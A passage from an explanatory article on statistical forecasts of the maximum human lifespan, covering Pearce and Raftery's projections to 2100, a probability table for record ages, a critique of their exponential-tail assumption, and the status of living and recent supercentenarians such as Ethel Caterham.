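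Pearce and Raftery extended the forecast to 2100 for 13 countries. They estimated a tail scale of 1.36 years from 1,119 supercentenarians. They also replaced the simple trends with the United Nations' method for projecting populations, which simulates many possible futures with different birth rates and life expectancies.

The projections count people aged 110 to 114 only once every five years, so most people who reach 110 die before they are counted. If h is the annual hazard of death, multiplying each count by 5h/(1 − e^(−5h)), or about 3.8, gives the number who reached 110 during the preceding five years. Pearce and Raftery then drew a hazard, a population path and a maximum age at random 100,000 times.

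| Age | Probability that someone reaches it by 2100 |
|---|---|
| 124 | 99.9% |
| 126 | 89% |
| 128 | 44% |
| 130 | 13% |
| 132 | 3% |
| 135 | 0.4% |

Above age 128, each extra year roughly halves the probability that the record will reach that age, because the yearly chance of survival is about one half. The median record is just under 128, based on about 300,000 people reaching 110. The data contain 1,119 such people, so the extrapolation factor is about 270.

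These probabilities include uncertainty about the hazard and the population, but they assume that the tail is exactly exponential, which leaves out a large source of uncertainty. With an average excess of 1.36 years, the 1-in-300,000 age is 127 for a shape of zero (an exponential tail), but 122 for a shape of −0.07 and 133 for a shape of 0.05, the ends of the interval in the review by Belzile and colleagues. Pearce and Raftery are therefore too confident when they give a new record by 2100 a probability of more than 99 per cent. Medical advances or a change in old-age care could also alter the death rate.

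*This is the oldest person in the world alive today* (Saunders, 2026) reports that Calment's record still stood in September 2026, which agrees with the forecasts. At the estimated hazard, about 6,400 people would have to reach 110 for an even chance that one of them would break her record, and the projections show no large increase in supercentenarians until at least 2030. On the slower of Rootzén and Zholud's two trends, the chance of a new record by the end of 2026 was at most about 9 per cent. Kane Tanaka of Japan died in 2022 aged 119, so the highest age since 2018 is already within their forecast range.

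The oldest living person, Ethel Caterham of Britain, turned 117 on 21 August 2026, as ABC News' *World's oldest living person celebrates 117th birthday* (2026) reported. She would pass Calment's age in early 2032. If her chance of surviving each year is one half, her chance of living that long was about 2 per cent on her birthday.
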